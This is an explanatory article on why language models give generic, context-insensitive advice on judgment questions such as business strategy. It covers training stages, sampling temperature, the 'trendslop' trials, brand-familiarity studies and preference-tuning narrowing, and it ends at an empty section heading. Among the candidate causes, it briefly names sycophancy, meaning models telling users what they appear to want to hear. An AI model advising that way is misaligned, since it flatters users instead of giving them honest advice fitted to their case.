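# Popular and generic advice from language models on questions of judgment

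## What generic advice is and how a model comes to give it

People regularly ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, what they should do. Several research groups have found that the models often give generic advice, which stays much the same when the facts of the case change. Suppose the owner of a regional building firm asks a chatbot whether to compete on price or on distinctive work. The owner explains that the firm has forty employees, builds mostly house extensions and small schools, and has two bigger rivals who keep underbidding it. The chatbot recommends distinctive work and gives four sensible reasons. That may be good advice, but the owner can't tell from the answer whether any of those details made a difference to it.

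Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. Roughly 6% sought personal guidance, and 26% of those concerned work and careers. The count includes only questions about what people should do in their own lives, so it would probably exclude the builder's question, and requests for advice in the wider sense are presumably more common.

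### Questions with no agreed right answer

The builder's question is an open-ended judgment task, meaning a question with several defensible answers and no agreed way to check which is right. Psychologists who study groups make a similar distinction, using terms Laughlin introduced in 1980. Intellective tasks, such as algebra problems, have a demonstrably correct answer, while judgmental tasks, such as jury verdicts, do not. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, write that for an answer to be demonstrable, people must, among other things, agree on a system for reaching it and have enough information to apply that system. The builder has no such system, because business strategy has no counterpart to the rules of algebra, and lacks the information, because nobody knows what rivals will bid next year. Levine and Smith also describe tasks as lying along a continuum. Whether the firm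 can afford a second crane this year is close to arithmetic, but whether it should want one depends much more on judgment.

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Importance of the Social Situation* (2016) counts business decisions among judgmental tasks. These have no correct answer to score against, so psychologists usually study how a group reached its decision. Researchers on language models can't mark advice on such questions either, so they look for patterns in it. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), for instance, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues asked six models 220 contested questions, including whether governments should cancel student debt and whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake. Questions of judgment are a narrower category than open-ended questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) lists a request for a May the 4th joke among its open-ended queries, but this isn't a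 question of judgment, because little depends on which of many good jokes the model gives.

There is some evidence on this question, though no agreed answer. *Differentiation, conformity, and construction firm performance* found that US construction firms that set themselves apart from rivals tended to perform better, which gives the chatbot's recommendation some support. But *Competitive Strategies and Performance of Construction Companies in Kisumu County, Kenya* (Abonda and Machuki, 2018) describes the wider research on strategy and performance as vast but without much consensus. A correlation across an industry also doesn't settle what one firm with two underbidding rivals should do.

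Advice can be common for different reasons. Popular advice is what most people, or most texts, recommend. Fashionable advice is popular now but was less so some years ago. Conventional advice is to do what a trade has long done; among builders, that might be to bid low and recover the margin on later changes to the job. Expert consensus is what people who have studied a question agree on, for reasons they can give. The same recommendation can be all of these at once, and the wording of a model's answer won't show the person asking which of them apply.

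An answer may also be popular because it is right. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the standard example of guessing a room's temperature, where the average of many guesses is likely to be more accurate than most of the individual ones. Levine and Smith mention research on animals, which copy the majority in some situations, for instance when finding things out for themselves is difficult. Collins, in *Group decision making*, reports a 1938 experiment by Thorndike in which a majority vote gave the correct answer 62% of the time, so the popular answer was informative but still wrong in more than a third of cases. Thorndike's questions had correct answers to score the votes against, but the builder's does not. A thousand articles that all repeat one management book also carry far less information than a thousand separate opinions.

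### Four patterns that look alike

Someone who says chatbots "always give the same advice" could mean that one model repeats itself, that different models give the same advice, that the advice doesn't change with context, or that it favors one side. Each of these can happen without the others.

A model can repeat its advice without agreeing with other models, ignoring context or leaning towards one course. The owner might ask one model the same question ten times, with the same facts, and get "distinctive work" ten times, while a second model recommends price every time. The first model might switch to price once the owner adds that the main customer is a council which must accept the lowest bid. Over a large set of builders, it might also recommend each course about as often as informed people would. Repetition of this kind is consistency, and most owners would want it.

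Suppose that two models each answer ten times and both split six to four in favour of distinctive work. The models agree closely with each other, although neither gives the same answer every time. If adding the council to the story reverses both splits, both models' answers depend on context. Neither model favours one course overall if it recommends the two equally often across many builders.

A model can also ignore context while giving varied answers, and variety hides this pattern more easily than any other. A model that in effect tosses a coin would favour price in half its answers, whether or not the council is involved. It would not always give the same answer or favour one option overall, and it would disagree with any model that responds to the facts. Its advice would still be generic, because the details of the case would not affect it.

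A model's lean toward one kind of advice shows up only over many cases. Suppose informed advisers would tell half of a group of builders to compete on price and the other half to do distinctive work. A model may vary its answers, and shift toward price when the facts favour it, yet still recommend distinctive work to 65% of the group. If another model leans toward price, both have a lean even though they disagree.

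There is some evidence that an answer a model repeats under one wording does not always persist in other contexts. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models to make arbitrary choices, 30 times in plain words and then once in each of 30 everyday scenarios. When asked for a random popular butterfly, one small model answered "Monarch" every time, and still did so in 93% of the scenarios, such as choosing a picture for a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it answered 42 on 73% of the plain requests but in only 13% of the scenarios. Across 4,442 such questions and four models, only about a quarter of the strongly repeated answers persisted in the scenarios. A researcher who tests a single wording will therefore overstate how fixed a model's answers are. These results apply only loosely to advice, because a scenario like the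 birthday invitation gives the model no reason to change its answer. A test of generic advice needs to vary facts that should change the advice, such as whether a customer must take the lowest bid.

Two further distinctions matter for reading the evidence. The first, from Dhingra's *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), is between variety across several answers and variety within one answer that lists several views. A chatbot that sends every builder the same balanced list of pros and cons has variety only within each answer. Dhingra also argues that whether variety is good depends on the task, so a builder might welcome it while brainstorming but resent it in a final recommendation. The second distinction is between a model's own lean and its response to the user's. Pradhan and colleagues first made each model pick one of two stated options (forced choice), then measured how far its advice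 moved when the user expressed a preference. An owner might express one by adding "I'd love to do more distinctive work" to the prompt, while the facts of the business stay the same.

### From training text to a recommendation

Developers build a model in stages, and any stage can introduce generic advice. The best-documented recent example is Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the training data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models.

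The first stage is pretraining. The developers cut a very large collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this, then 100 billion more meant to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then 50 billion (for the smaller model) or 100 billion (for the larger) from a mix that taught the models to handle long documents. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to act as an adviser. After the builder's question, it might well produce a question from another builder, as might appear next on an online forum.

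In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example answers, and the base model learns to respond to prompts by imitating those answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different text. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million examples for the small version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step. The answers to ordinary chat prompts came from DeepSeek R1, another company's model. Training on another model's answers is one way models from different developers could come to give similar advice, even if their pretraining text differed.

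The next stage is preference tuning, further training toward answers that human or AI raters prefer. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In the older method, developers train a separate reward model to predict the choices, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization, a newer method, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. The way answers are chosen varies between models. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* mentions paid workers who help through "preference selection". For the step-by-step version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, assuming without any comparison that the large model's was better. The tastes of human raters therefore can't explain generic advice equally well in every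 model.

Many developers add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem, an automatic checker marks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This works for mathematics and code, but no program can mark the advice given to the builder. Olmo 3's roughly 100,000 prompts for this stage also included general chat, where a second language model judged the answers. A question about business strategy could only have been included as general chat.

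The trained model answers the builder's question one token at a time. It produces a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure, called sampling, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones less so, and as T approaches zero, the chance of picking the most likely token approaches 100%. Ettinger and colleagues tested their chat models at a temperature of 0.6 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. With that restriction, a course of action to which the model gives a 3% chance may never appear, however often the owner asks.

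### How 60% can become 100%

Suppose that 60% of the relevant texts favour distinctive work (option A) and 40% favour price (option B), and that the model can state its choice in one token. In pretraining, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives A the probability p, its average penalty is

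−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p).

This loss is smallest at p = 0.6, where it is about 0.67. If the model gave A a probability of 0.99, the loss would be about 1.85. So pretraining alone pushes the model toward the proportions in the text and penalizes it for exaggerating them.

Suppose a hundred builders ask a model to choose between A and B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If it samples at a temperature of 1, about 60 of them get A and 40 get B. At 0.6 the share of A rises to 66%, and at 0.2 to 88%. If the model always gives the likeliest answer, all hundred get A, so a modest majority in the text becomes unanimous advice. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, write that next-token prediction itself "favors high-probability continuations". But in this example prediction alone preserves the 60/40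 split, so the narrowing seems to require either a lower sampling temperature or later training, which can change the probability itself. If preference tuning raises A from 0.6 to 0.95, sampling at a temperature of 1 won't restore the original split.

The proportions also depend on which texts count as "relevant". Texts about strategy in general may favour distinctive work by 60 to 40, while texts about firms whose customers choose the lowest bid may favour it by perhaps 20 to 80. If a builder has such customers, a model that uses this fact should recommend distinctive work about 20% of the time instead of 60%. A model that recommends it 60% of the time whatever the builder's situation is giving generic advice, even though four builders in ten hear the minority view.

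Real models seem to exaggerate common answers. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares feedback on student essays from people and from models. Corrections made up 25% of the human comments and 56% of the models', and commands appeared in 47% of the human comments and 73% of the models'. The human figures provide a baseline for the same task, but they don't show where the excess came from, and the human comments in the study may not have the same proportions as the feedback in the training text.

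Vo and colleagues come closer to locating it by running their arbitrary-choice test on a small Olmo 3 model after each stage of training. They counted a question as biased when the model gave the same answer to more than 65% of the 30 plain requests. By that measure, 17.8% of questions were biased after pretraining, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference tuning and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. Almost all of the increase came from questions where the preferred answer changed with the scenario; the share where it stayed the same rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%. The temperature was 0.6 throughout, which inflates every figure somewhat but can't by itself explain the rise. For this model, later training mainly added repetition, and most of the answers that held across scenarios were already there after pretraining. It is less certain that the same is true of advice about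 a building firm, since choosing a butterfly doesn't require weighing reasons.

### Four views of the cause

Researchers and commentators have put forward, or could reasonably defend, four views of why the builder hears what so many others hear:

- Models repeat the fashions of their training text, and so produce what Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, named "trendslop", fashionable advice that ignores the case at hand.
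- Preference tuning narrows a wider range of advice, partly through typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text when quality is equal.
- Models tell users what they appear to believe or want to hear, a habit known as sycophancy, and many users arrive with popular ideas.
- Common advice is usually good advice, so a competent adviser would give much the same recommendation to most people who ask.

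## The view that models repeat the fashions of their training text

The main evidence for this view is the article in which Romasanta and colleagues introduced the word "trendslop". *Harvard Business Review* published it on March 16, 2026, and according to Fortune (2026), Esade Business School in Barcelona led the research. The article claims that leading models recommend the same few fashionable strategies almost regardless of a company's circumstances. Its explanation, which needs separate evidence, is that those strategies dominate what people write online.

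### Seven choices, fifty runs each

The researchers tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and GPT-5, which they reached through OpenAI's programming interface instead of its chat product. Each model had to pick one of two options in seven strategic dilemmas:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration or exploitation | Fund new markets and breakthroughs | Get more from the existing business |
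| Centralization or decentralization | Keep authority at head office | Give local units autonomy |
| Short term or long term | Secure this quarter's earnings | Invest over several years |
| Competition or collaboration | Take market share from rivals | Expand the market with partners |
| Radical or incremental innovation | Make risky, disruptive changes | Make steady improvements |
| Differentiation or commoditization | Charge more for something distinctive | Sell a standard product at low cost |
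| Automation or augmentation | Replace workers with technology | Use technology to extend workers' skills |

The builder's choice between distinctive work and price is a version of the differentiation dilemma.

The researchers gave each model each choice 50 times and recorded how often it picked each option. For most of the choices, all seven models strongly favored the same option, at similar rates. They overwhelmingly favored differentiation over commoditization, consistently preferred augmentation to automation, and almost always chose the long term, however urgent the company's immediate problems. They disagreed only about exploration and exploitation, where ChatGPT leaned heavily toward exploration. Romasanta and colleagues suggest that this disagreement may reflect "ambidexterity", the idea in strategy research that a firm should do both.

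### More than 30,000 further trials on ChatGPT

To test whether better prompts would change the answers, the researchers ran over 15,000 trials on ChatGPT in which they reversed the order of the options, told the model it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, or promised a reward for success. For differentiation and augmentation, none of these changes reduced the share of the usual answer by as much as 2%. For the other five choices, they typically moved the answers by 22%, sometimes toward the usual answer and sometimes away from it.

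Most of that movement came from the order of the options. Reversing it made the usual answer 19% less likely, which suggests that some of the original lean was a preference for an option's position. If ChatGPT chose collaboration 90% of the time with one order and 71% with the reverse, the fairest estimate of its lean would be the average, about 80%, and a researcher who used only the first order would overstate it. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports a similar effect in a different task, where models chose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. Minor details of presentation, such as order, led to stable preferences that later evidence did little to change. The leans toward differentiation and augmentation remained after the reversal, so they are the most reliable findings of the trendslop study.

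Another set of over 15,000 trials varied the company that ChatGPT was advising. The list included multinationals, banks, healthcare organizations, nonprofits, tech startups, a traditional construction company and a Chinese firm. Descriptions ranged from a bare mention of the industry to a detailed scenario. On average, context shifted the share of usual answers by 11%, again in both directions. Detailed scenarios weakened the model's general preferences, but it still tended toward them.

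Romasanta and colleagues describe their contexts by industry and amount of detail but do not say which option was better in each, so it is hard to tell whether 11% is too little. If differentiation suits the bank and the nonprofit equally well, a good adviser would recommend it to both. The trials may have varied few facts that should change the advice.

### The hybrid trap

The trials described so far forced the model to choose. When Romasanta and colleagues let ChatGPT answer freely, it often recommended both options, such as differentiation together with low cost, or radical together with incremental innovation. They call this the "hybrid trap". Strategy scholars have long warned that a firm that tries to do both ends up "stuck in the middle", because the two strategies require conflicting abilities. To win on price, the builder would need standard designs, cheap materials and a crew that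 moves quickly from one job to the next. Distinctive work needs an architect's time and room for changes, which would raise the builder's bids. Romasanta and colleagues advise managers to treat a hybrid recommendation as a warning sign.

The hybrid answers also make the forced-choice results harder to interpret. Few people ask a chatbot to pick one of two words, so "do both" may be closer to the advice that managers actually get. A model that sends every builder toward distinctive work could push a whole industry in one direction and make firms more alike, as the word "trendslop" suggests. Telling every builder to do both is also generic advice, but it couldn't have that effect because it leaves the hard part of the decision to the owner. Doing both isn't always a mistake, either. The article mentions ambidexterity, which is a recommendation to combine exploration with exploitation.

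### From popular words to popular advice

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the models' leanings to their training text. It includes a vast amount of news, social media and popular books, in which some business ideas have pleasant associations and others sound outdated. Models predict words from these associations, so they produce the most socially desirable answer "as per the average of the internet". Michael Porter, whose work is a foundation of strategy research, treated cost leadership as a sound and often superior position, and Walmart and Costco have built very large businesses on it. But the internet has far more advice about finding a "unique value proposition" than accounts of efficient supply chains, so on this explanation the models repeat what tens of thousands of blog posts say about differentiation instead of following Porter.

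This account combines two mechanisms that can produce different answers. "Automation" is presumably a much more common word in business writing than "augmentation", yet the models preferred augmentation, so word frequency can't explain the result. Texts might recommend augmentation more often, even if they mention it less, or the models might favor whichever option sounds kinder. Romasanta and colleagues suggest the second explanation when they write that automation and centralization "evoke Orwellian images". But preference tuning could equally lead models to favor kind-sounding answers, if raters reward them.

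The labels may have contributed too. Most companies would regard commoditization as something that happens to them when customers stop seeing a difference between products, whereas Porter's term, "cost leadership", sounds like an achievement. If the prompts offered "commoditization", the models may have rejected it because the word is unattractive, and a manager who asked about becoming the cheapest reliable supplier might get different advice. Repeating the trials with both labels would easily settle this.

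### What the trials leave open

The article treats an even split as the mark of a neutral model. But an adviser who repeats sound advice about one firm 50 times is only being consistent. If the question doesn't describe a particular firm, the right share for each option depends on how many firms do better with it, and there is no reason to expect an even split.

A lopsided share is also a poor measure of how strongly a model favors an option. *Failure to Mix* (2025) tested whether models could give answers in specified proportions, and every model failed. One of its examples is a game in which an established company tries to match the product that a newcomer launches. The model, playing the newcomer, reasoned that its rival would expect an affordable product, so it chose a luxury one. A rival who followed the same reasoning would match that too, so the newcomer needs to be unpredictable.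 A model that commits this firmly to one option could give 50 identical answers even if it only slightly prefers differentiation.

No managers answered the same seven questions. Romasanta and colleagues compare the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant", but they did not ask any junior consultants, who might have leaned just as far. Fortune similarly suggests that AI advice may be an old problem in a new medium. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) did compare models with people in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*. They used data from a startup accelerator and a startup competition, and found that models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. But their study concerns the quality of strategies, and a set of good strategies can still be very alike.

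The least supported part of this view is the link between the leans and the training text. All seven models had been through every stage of training, so any stage could have produced the result. To isolate the text's effect, researchers could put the same choices to a base model, or train two models on collections that differ only in their business advice. They could also count recommendations in a published training collection such as Olmo 3's. Some researchers have measured how the variety of answers changes from stage to stage, but not for these seven choices. The word "trend" also implies change over time, and the trials did not compare models trained on text from different years.

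As of early December 2026, Romasanta and colleagues do not appear to have published a full paper with their prompts and data. The library database EBSCO lists their work as a *Harvard Business Review* digital article. Other researchers can copy the general design, but they can't rerun the trials exactly or check how much the results depended on the prompts' wording. The study gives good evidence that ChatGPT tends to choose differentiation and augmentation under many prompts, but much weaker evidence about why it does so.

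### Famous brands and the language of the question

Two later studies come closer to testing frequency, although they concern what to buy, not how to run a company. The first uses brand fame as a proxy for how often a name appears in the training text. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from brands they had invented. The ratings, prices, review counts and ingredients were identical. A model that ignored names would have recommended the real brand about 10% of the time, but the models recommended it in all 670 trials.

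That advantage largely disappeared when the products differed. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications than a real one, the models chose the real brand less than 5% of the time. Chu and Hou estimate that an extra 0.075 stars, or a price 7.3% lower, was enough for the invented brand to win half of the comparisons. Claude Sonnet favored famous brands most. With the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 22% of comparisons with Claude, 83% with Gemini 3 Flash and 92% with GPT-4o-mini. Over 14,395 trials, ratings, prices and reviews accounted for 82.4% of the variation in rankings, position in the list for 6.5% and brand for 1.2%. These shares partly reflect how widely the researchers chose to vary quality.

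So familiarity worked as a tiebreaker. A bare question about strategy resembles the list of identical products, because it gives no reason to prefer either option except how familiar or attractive each one sounds. That could explain why the models leaned so far in the basic trendslop trials. It fits less well with the finding that context shifted the answers by only 11% on average, since a detailed scenario should break a tie. Perhaps the scenarios contained no decisive fact. It is also easier to see that 4.4 stars is better than 4.3 than to work out how a company's customers should affect its strategy.

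The experiment does not show that a very common name beats a moderately common one, because it compared known brands with invented names that appeared nowhere in the training text. Choosing the known brand when everything else is equal is defensible, since a reputation carries some information. The models' choices were less sensible when Chu and Hou added invented clinical findings or similar claims of authority to an unknown brand's description. The models then chose that brand 73.3% of the time, although the product had not changed.

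In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Żatuchin (2026) asked ChatGPT for accounting software for freelancers, changing the language of the question while keeping the internet connection in the same city. Each condition was run six times. From Oslo, the Norwegian question produced the Norwegian products Fiken, Tripletex and Conta every time and no global ones. The English question produced FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave every time, and Fiken only once. From Tallinn, ChatGPT named an Estonian supplier in every answer to the Estonian question and in none of the answers to the English one. Two of the six English answers mentioned that Estonian tax and invoicing rules favored a local system, but still listed only foreign products.

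English writing about accounting software presumably mentions QuickBooks far more often than Fiken, so the frequency account predicts this result. But it doesn't easily explain some of the others. Questions in Russian from Tallinn produced Estonian suppliers in four of six runs and never a Russian one, and questions in Turkish from Berlin mostly produced German suppliers. ChatGPT was evidently using the person's location as well as the language. For project management software, no domestic supplier appeared in any language, although Germany and Estonia both have some. Żatuchin suggests that language matters where national rules shape the product, as they do in accounting, but this is only a guess, because there was just one product category of each kind.

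The pattern might come from web search instead of training. ChatGPT may have searched in the language of the question, and the pages it found could have determined the list. Żatuchin could not rule this out. Each condition also had only six runs, and Żatuchin heads a company that sells measurements of this kind. Still, the builder can learn from the Tallinn answers that a model can mention a fact about someone's situation without using it in the recommendation.

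### The argument from architecture

In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride (2026) makes the stronger claim that the design of language models prevents them from doing much more than restating and recombining common ideas. The paper appeared in *Strategy Science* in March 2026, the same month as the trendslop article.

On this view, training gives the most weight to patterns that occur often, and sampling then favors the likeliest tokens, so both steps make rare ideas less likely to appear. McBride imagines a collection in which 90% of texts credit *Hamlet* to Shakespeare and 10% to Marlowe, and expects a model at its usual settings to answer Shakespeare almost every time. "Mean" is used loosely here for what is typical of the text relevant to the prompt.

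McBride cites 2023 experiments by McCoy and colleagues. The models they tested could handle a simple code that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which is common online, but failed with shifts of 2 or 8 places, though the rule is just as easy. The models also recalled the birthdays of famous people 99% of the time and those of rarely mentioned people about 23% of the time. Even if a current model succeeded on an unusual code, how often something appears in the training text could still affect its performance on other tasks.

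*Mean Articulation Machines* ranks strategic tasks by difficulty. Summarizing documents, applying a standard framework and combining familiar ideas are among the easiest. The hardest is finding a new idea that is right even though it contradicts several things nearly everyone in the field believes. McBride's example is the iPhone. In 2006 the industry expected a good phone to have physical keys or a stylus, a removable battery, a cut-down operating system, a plastic screen and a fast 3G connection. Apple rejected all five expectations. McBride argues that a model trained on the text of the time would have suggested a somewhat better BlackBerry, and that a model trained on the physics of 1905 would have missed special relativity. McBride concludes that models with the current architecture "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs".

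McBride argues that a user who tells the model to reject the conventional view must still know which belief to reject, and in what way. This is a fair point about the builder, who could ask for an unconventional strategy and receive ten, with no sign of which would work. But the iPhone is a favorable example for contrarians, because many products that defied industry opinion failed. An adviser who backed every such idea would have a poor record.

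The argument also has a gap, because suppressing unlikely tokens doesn't necessarily suppress unlikely conclusions. A conclusion that appears in no text can follow from a series of ordinary steps. For example, the product of two long random numbers is almost certainly not on the internet, but anyone can work it out with the multiplication method taught in school. Suppressing unlikely tokens may still suppress an unlikely conclusion when the model answers immediately, or when no series of ordinary steps leads to it.

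### The Riemann hypothesis

A result in mathematics has since directly tested the claim about science. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean community certified that the code proves the hypothesis. No model could have copied the proof from its training text, because nobody had written one. The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, ironically uses an old insult for models that supposedly only repeat what they have read.

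Someone who accepts McBride's argument could credit the proof to the human partner. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and thinks that current AI could not have done it alone. That may be true of this proof, but other results needed much less guidance. Torres reports that OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes how a 23-year-old with no advanced training used ChatGPT to obtain a proof by a method that no human had thought of.

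A better defense is that the Riemann hypothesis was the popular answer. Riemann himself thought it "very probable", and most mathematicians agreed, so the proof confirmed what people believed, whereas McBride's hardest task requires an idea that goes against the consensus. Some other results come closer to that, such as AI's disproof in May 2026 of a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years, which De Toffoli and Duede mention in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Their objection that AI proofs give people no understanding concerns the value of the proofs, not whether models can go beyond familiar ideas.

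Models have also found unfamiliar methods. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked toward a proof, as saying that the AI's version "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones specialists already knew. A model that could only repeat its field's typical ideas would not have found this proof.

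Checking helps explain how this is possible. Suppose that a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ,

which is about 99.3% when *n* is 5,000. An automatic checker can pick out the valid proofs. Without one, about five good answers would be hidden among 5,000, and choosing the most frequent answer would probably throw them away. The rarity of a good idea is therefore much less of a problem in mathematics than in business strategy, which has no such checker.

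The mathematical results refute the claim that architecture rules out breakthroughs, but they don't show that models give original advice on questions of judgment. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Reasoning skills learned from mathematics may carry over to other subjects, but how much they improve strategic advice is an open question. The trendslop trials date from March 2026 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about models released since.

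A formal checker isn't always needed to move a model away from a familiar answer. The skincare models had none, but clear evidence in the prompt was enough, and they abandoned the famous brand when another product had a slightly better rating. The pull toward familiar answers is probably strongest when a question can't be checked and the facts of the case don't obviously favor either side, as with many disputed strategic choices.

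But some parts of strategy can be scored. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to the journal issue that contains McBride's paper, predicts that companies will hand decisions to AI first where they can measure its performance, as they did with algorithmic trading. It describes a study where machine-learning systems predicted the stock market's reaction to acquisitions better than human decision makers did. In the same issue, the strategy researcher Felipe Csaszar argues that progress depends on making strategy verifiable enough for AI to learn from results. Teppo Felin, another contributor, replies that AI is designed to draw on the past, while strategy requires reasoning about futures that don't yet exist. The new proofs weaken Felin's argument as a general claim, since the models that produced them also learned from the past. His doubt about strategy still applies, because a company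 can't test an imagined future the way Lean tests a proof.

Making strategy measurable could also introduce a new bias. The builder can count the bids won each month, but a reputation for distinctive work may take years to bring in business. A model that learned from the monthly count might recommend low prices to everyone instead of distinctive work.

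## The view that preference tuning narrows the range of advice

Some researchers attribute language models' repetitive answers in general to the later stages of training, which turn a base model into an assistant. On their view, the base model can still give most of the answers in its training text, including unfashionable ones, but the later stages make all but one or a few of them very unlikely. This narrowing is usually called mode collapse.

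If opinion in the training text splits 60/40, pretraining alone would roughly preserve that split, so later training is an obvious possible cause when a model's advice is nearly unanimous. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama base model with Tulu 3, a series of assistants trained from it, and scored how much each model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, from 0% to 100%. The base model scored 22.5%, and the version after preference tuning scored 5.3%.

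Zhang and colleagues think the preferences themselves cause much of the narrowing. If they are right, preference tuning would narrow a model's answers even when done perfectly.

### How a taste for the familiar narrows a model

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before, and to judge text truer and better when it is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues infer that raters will tend to choose the more familiar of two equally good answers, a tendency called typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model gives it, since a base model has learned what text usually looks like.

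Take a single question, and let y be any possible answer to it. The account uses these quantities:

- p₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives to the answer.
- u(y) is how good the answer really is.
- r(y) is the reward, a score for how much raters like the answer.
- α is the strength of the raters' typicality bias.
- β is how strongly the developers hold the tuned model near the base model.

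The reward is the answer's real quality plus a bonus for being typical:

r(y) = u(y) + α ln p₀(y).

Preference tuning looks for new probabilities, p(y), that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. Formally, it maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average of ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] over the tuned model's answers, and it grows as p moves away from p₀. At the best p, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That is only true if r(y) − β ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] has the same value for every answer, which makes p(y) proportional to p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Substituting the formula for the reward gives

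p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

The exponential term gives more weight to better answers. The other term raises the base model's probability to the power γ, which is greater than 1 whenever raters have any typicality bias.

Suppose a base model divides its answers 50/30/20 among three equally good strategies, and α is twice β, so γ is 3. Cubing the three shares gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which become about 78%, 17% and 5% when rescaled to add up to one. Sampling from the base model at a temperature of one third would have the same effect. When answers are equally good, a slight preference for the familiar determines which one is favored, much as brand fame did with the identical skincare products.

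The formula treats the base model as the starting point, but preference tuning usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. The account therefore leaves out any narrowing during supervised fine-tuning.

### How strong the bias is

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and tested whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* gives α as 0.57 with one base model used to measure typicality and 0.65 with another. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful, instead of 50%. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, α was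 lower, between 0.46 and 0.49.

AI raters may have the same bias. Zhang and colleagues checked four preference datasets, including one in which GPT-4 had rated the answers, and found that base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. But they did not control for quality in this check, and good answers may be more probable. Even the HelpSteer test controlled only for correctness, so raters may have preferred the more typical of two correct answers because it was clearer or better organized, which would not be a bias.

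Another problem is that the estimate of α uses an answer's average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. These are the same for a one-token answer, so if β is 0.1, an α of 0.57 gives a γ of 6.7. For a 300-token answer, the equivalent α on the total is only 0.57/300, and γ is about 1.02. On this reading, typicality bias could strongly affect a forced choice between two words but would hardly change which strategy a full-length answer recommends. The HelpSteer result is good evidence that the bias exists but much weaker evidence that it causes most of the narrowing.

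Preference tuning could narrow advice even without typicality bias. Suppose a base model's recommendations split evenly between distinctive work and price, and raters prefer the answer that recommends distinctive work in 60% of comparisons. In the standard model of preferences, that answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4055. If β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.4055/0.1), or about 58. The tuned model then recommends distinctive work 98% of the time, although raters preferred the other answer in 40% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers blamed the training procedure for favoring the majority in this way, and they present typicality bias as an additional cause.

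### Narrow advice can still fit the case

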